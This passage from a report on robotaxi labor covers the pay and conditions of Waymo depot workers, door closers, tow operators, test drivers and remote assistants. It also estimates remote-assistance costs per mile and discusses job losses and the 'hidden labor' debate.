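Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports from the interview that handlers earn $29 an hour, train for a week and learn which depot they will work at two hours before a shift. The worker also told Reist they were hired without a job interview, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. One anonymous worker's account can't represent every depot, but the pay is within the $24 to $30 an hour that Transdev's *L1* job listing offers for similar work in Los Angeles. Transdev presents this entry-level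 job as the first step on a clear career path.

Each depot has a staff of about 70, according to Jalopnik. If each of the 14 cities it counts had one such depot, the depots would employ 980 people, more than three times the minimum of 294 remote assistants Waymo needs on its payroll. San Francisco has several depots, which would raise the total, but those in newer cities may be smaller.

The San Francisco worker said that mechanics, unlike handlers, were not contractors, but in Atlanta the car dealer AutoNation supplies them. WSB-TV's *Former mechanic claims he lacked safe tools for repairing Waymos* reports that Michael Shannon, who worked in the Atlanta shop, said technicians there lacked insulated gloves and tools for work on high-voltage batteries in 2025, and that he bought his own. Waymo said it had investigated and found that all the technicians had proper equipment. Shannon also showed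 the station a text message in which a San Francisco mechanic complained of similar shortages.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former Lyft drivers in Nashville now clean and service the Waymo cars used for Lyft rides there.

### Door closers, tow trucks and test drivers

Waymo's cars can't drive with a door open, so if a passenger leaves one ajar, someone has to come and close it. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* describes a trial in which a delivery driver was offered $6.25 to go to a car and another $5 for proof of closing the door. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed the trial.

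Waymo also finds tow operators through an app called Honk. Operators have reported earning up to $24 for closing a door and $80 for a tow (Fortune, 2026). Evangelica Cuevas, who runs a towing company in Los Angeles, said her staff can spend up to an hour looking for the car and that the fee doesn't always cover fuel and labor (Jacobs, in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*).

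Test drivers work before a service opens and whenever the software or the area changes. Transdev offers road testing and mapping as well as depot management. In March 2025, its job listing *Autonomous Vehicle Operator* (2025) offered a starting wage of $28 an hour for operating and evaluating cars in Los Angeles for six to eight hours a day. Waymo had earlier found most of its test drivers through the staffing agency Adecco. Claims Journal (2020) reported that one of these drivers thought Adecco had oversold the chance of a permanent job at Waymo. Adecco replied that it clearly described the jobs as temporary.

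| Work | Employer or intermediary | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| Depot work, San Francisco | Transdev | $29 an hour |
| Depot work, Los Angeles | Transdev | $24 to $30 an hour |
| Test driving, Los Angeles | Transdev | From $28 an hour |
| Closing a door | DoorDash | Up to $11.25 a job |
| Closing a door | Honk | Up to $24 a job |
| Towing a car | Honk | $60 to $80 a job |

The hourly jobs pay about the same, but a tow operator who is paid $24 to close a robotaxi's door, and takes an hour to do it, has to cover the truck and fuel out of that money.

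### At the remote desk

Pony.ai's assistants have described their work to KrASIA, a business news site. One of them, Lan Zhi, may call one passenger about an unfastened seat belt, then another about earphones left in the car. If a traffic officer is turning vehicles away from a closed road, she looks at the scene and suggests another route. She also checks a car's plan to move aside for an ambulance. The car carries out each maneuver. Pony.ai had told investors that its assistants no longer checked on passengers at pickup and drop-off, but they evidently still do some passenger care.

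About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines. The San Francisco depot worker claimed that in an emergency, only a remote operator in the Philippines or a senior employee with a work phone can take control of a stuck car. But Waymo says the only assistants who can move a stopped car work in the United States. The depot worker probably has no first-hand knowledge of the remote centers, and may have seen a car move after receiving advice and assumed that someone was steering it. An interview with an assistant in the Philippines would be better evidence on this point, and on pay and working conditions there.

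### What remote assistance costs

The estimates here are this report's own and assume a wage of $20 an hour. Waymo has 70 assistants on duty at any time, who together work 11,760 hours a week. Their wages come to $235,200 a week, which is 59 cents a trip, or 5.9 cents for each of the fleet's 4 million weekly miles. A taxi driver who earns the same wage and averages 12 mph costs $1.67 a mile, 28 times as much.

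Passengers don't pay for empty miles. Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* (2026) reports on a study that found robotaxis drive about 45 percent of their miles without a passenger, much like ordinary taxis. Remote assistance costs 10.7 cents a mile when its total cost is spread over the other 55 percent.

| Assumed hourly cost | Per mile driven | Per mile with a passenger | Per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.9 cents | 5.3 cents | $0.29 |
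| $20 | 5.9 cents | 10.7 cents | $0.59 |
| $30 | 8.8 cents | 16.0 cents | $0.88 |
| $40 | 11.8 cents | 21.4 cents | $1.18 |

Fares suggest a smaller cost gap between remote assistants and drivers. A typical ride with a human driver costs about $2 a mile, according to The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up*. Salvador, citing the International Energy Agency, writes that the driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. At those rates, the driver costs roughly $1 per passenger mile, and remote assistance costs about a tenth of that. The comparison at 12 mph overstates the saving. With 45 percent empty miles, a driver paid $20 an hour at that speed would cost about $3 per passenger mile, more than the whole fare. Drivers must on average go faster than 12 mph or earn less than $20 an hour.

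The 6-cent figure excludes payroll taxes, benefits, supervisors, vendors' profits and offices. If these added 40 percent, the cost would rise to about 8 cents. Depot labor could well cost more. The hypothetical 980 depot workers, working 40 hours a week at $29 an hour, would cost 28 cents a mile at the same mileage. Rider support, repairs and towing would add to these costs.

Older forecasts put the cost of remote staff much higher. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* describes a model that allowed $211,662 a year for remote oversight, about what it costs to keep one person on duty around the clock at $24 an hour. That would make a single car uneconomical, but spread across the 43 vehicles Waymo has per assistant, it comes to about $4,900 per vehicle a year.

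Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, also found that costs are very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. If an assistant costs $20 an hour and cars average 12 mph, one assistant for every five moving cars costs 33 cents a mile. One for every 28, roughly Waymo's ratio, costs 6 cents, and doubling the number of cars per assistant to 56 would save only 3 cents more.

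### How many jobs remain

In 2024, Kaplan and colleagues modeled a taxi service and a robotaxi service, using observed rides, documents and 27 interviews. In their model, robotaxis had lower operating costs than taxis, but labor remained a significant cost. If work moved from taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76 percent, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. In a 2023 paper, the researchers counted over 830,000 jobs in American taxi and ride-hailing services, so a complete switch would eliminate roughly 470,000 to 630,000 of them. Salvador points out that the range is a modeled scenario that depends on staffing ratios, not a count of jobs already lost.

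Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the technology isn't taking human work and points to the technicians and operators it needs (Burleigh, 2026). The same article cites an estimate by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, of 190 workers per 1,000 vehicles. If 1,000 taxis had one driver each, replacing those drivers with 190 workers would cut employment by 81 percent, more than the academic model predicts. The estimate may be too low, since Waymo's remote assistants alone would fill about half of the 190 jobs. Either way, it supports Mawakana's claim that robotaxis create jobs, but contradicts the idea that they don't eliminate any.

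Taxi drivers can lose income before they lose their jobs. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) describes a study of taxi drivers in Wuhan, China, based on more than 200,000 daily observations from 2024. The drivers' average daily income fell by 11 percent after robotaxis arrived, even though they worked longer.

The new jobs also suit different people. The Irish Times stresses that newcomers to a country often choose taxi driving because they can set their own hours around study or family. A depot worker who earns $29 an hour but learns the location of a shift two hours before it starts has less of that freedom.

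### The idea of hidden labor

Researchers have several names for human work that people mistake for automation. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri describe people who do small online tasks, such as labeling images, that software assigns and customers never see. They argue that each advance in automation creates new tasks for people, many of them temporary. Closing robotaxi doors fits this description well, because software sends a stranger to do one small job that may disappear when Waymo's cars can close their own doors. Remote assistants fit it less well because they have training, certificates and regular shifts.

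Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined "heteromation" for computer systems that depend on people, often the users themselves, to do essential work for little or no pay. In robotaxi fleets, public employees do some of this work. During San Francisco's power cut, city dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo, and first responders moved cars out of the way. The city paid for that time, which no staffing ratio includes.

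The writer Astra Taylor uses "fauxtomation" for a more deliberate kind of concealment, in which companies hide human labor to make machines look cleverer than they are. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), the MIT historian of technology David Mindell draws on robots in the deep sea, the air and space to argue that automation moves and changes people's work more than it removes it. If he is right, the presence of people behind a robotaxi is not evidence of deception. A later book he wrote with David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds, excerpted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, identified jobs around automated vehicles in safety driving, dispatch, customer service and maintenance.

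### Does remote help make autonomy an illusion?

After Waymo told the Senate about its overseas staff in February 2026, the technology site TechSpot published a blunter version of Taylor's charge (Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*). The article first described cars "switching control" to remote drivers, but TechSpot later added a correction saying that the staff supply information while the system keeps control. The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* called much of the alarm needless. The argument mixes up three claims: that robotaxis need people, that people drive them, and that companies conceal people's work.

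Robotaxis need human help. No company that answered Senator Markey claimed to operate without remote staff, and the December power cut showed what happens when those staff can't keep up. Missy Cummings, the former federal safety adviser, wants rules for backup remote operations, which would make sense only if fleets depend on such operations. But a robotaxi can need help and still drive itself most of the time.

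The claim that people drive the cars is false for Waymo's ordinary service, judging by its staffing figures and the TÜV SÜD audit. It is partly true of Tesla, which allows remote driving as a last resort. At the February hearing, a Tesla executive told senators that nobody could access the driving controls from outside the vehicle. He may have been referring to hackers, but his answer was at best incomplete.

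Companies say their remote staff advise the cars and do not drive them, but Philip Koopman regards these staff as drivers in a practical sense. The Austin school bus case supports him on responsibility, since a car made an illegal pass after an assistant answered "No." However, an air traffic controller can also cause a crash with one wrong word without flying the plane. It seems better to keep the companies' distinction and still hold remote assistants' work to safety standards as strict as those for driving.

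Waymo publicly described its remote assistants in 2024, but it still withholds how often they answer requests for help. The public therefore cannot judge how much human help a "fully autonomous" ride involves.

Contracting also makes depot work harder to see. A passenger has no reason to know that Transdev employs the person who cleaned the car, and when Shannon complained about safety equipment in Atlanta, Waymo said that AutoNation was responsible for handling most workers' concerns. Many companies contract out cleaning and repairs, so this doesn't prove an intention to hide anyone. "In the age of AI, it's easy to forget about human labor," Leah Kaplan said in George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024). Her remark fits the depot workers, whom few people had asked about, but not the data on how often cars request help, which the companies refused to provide when Markey asked.
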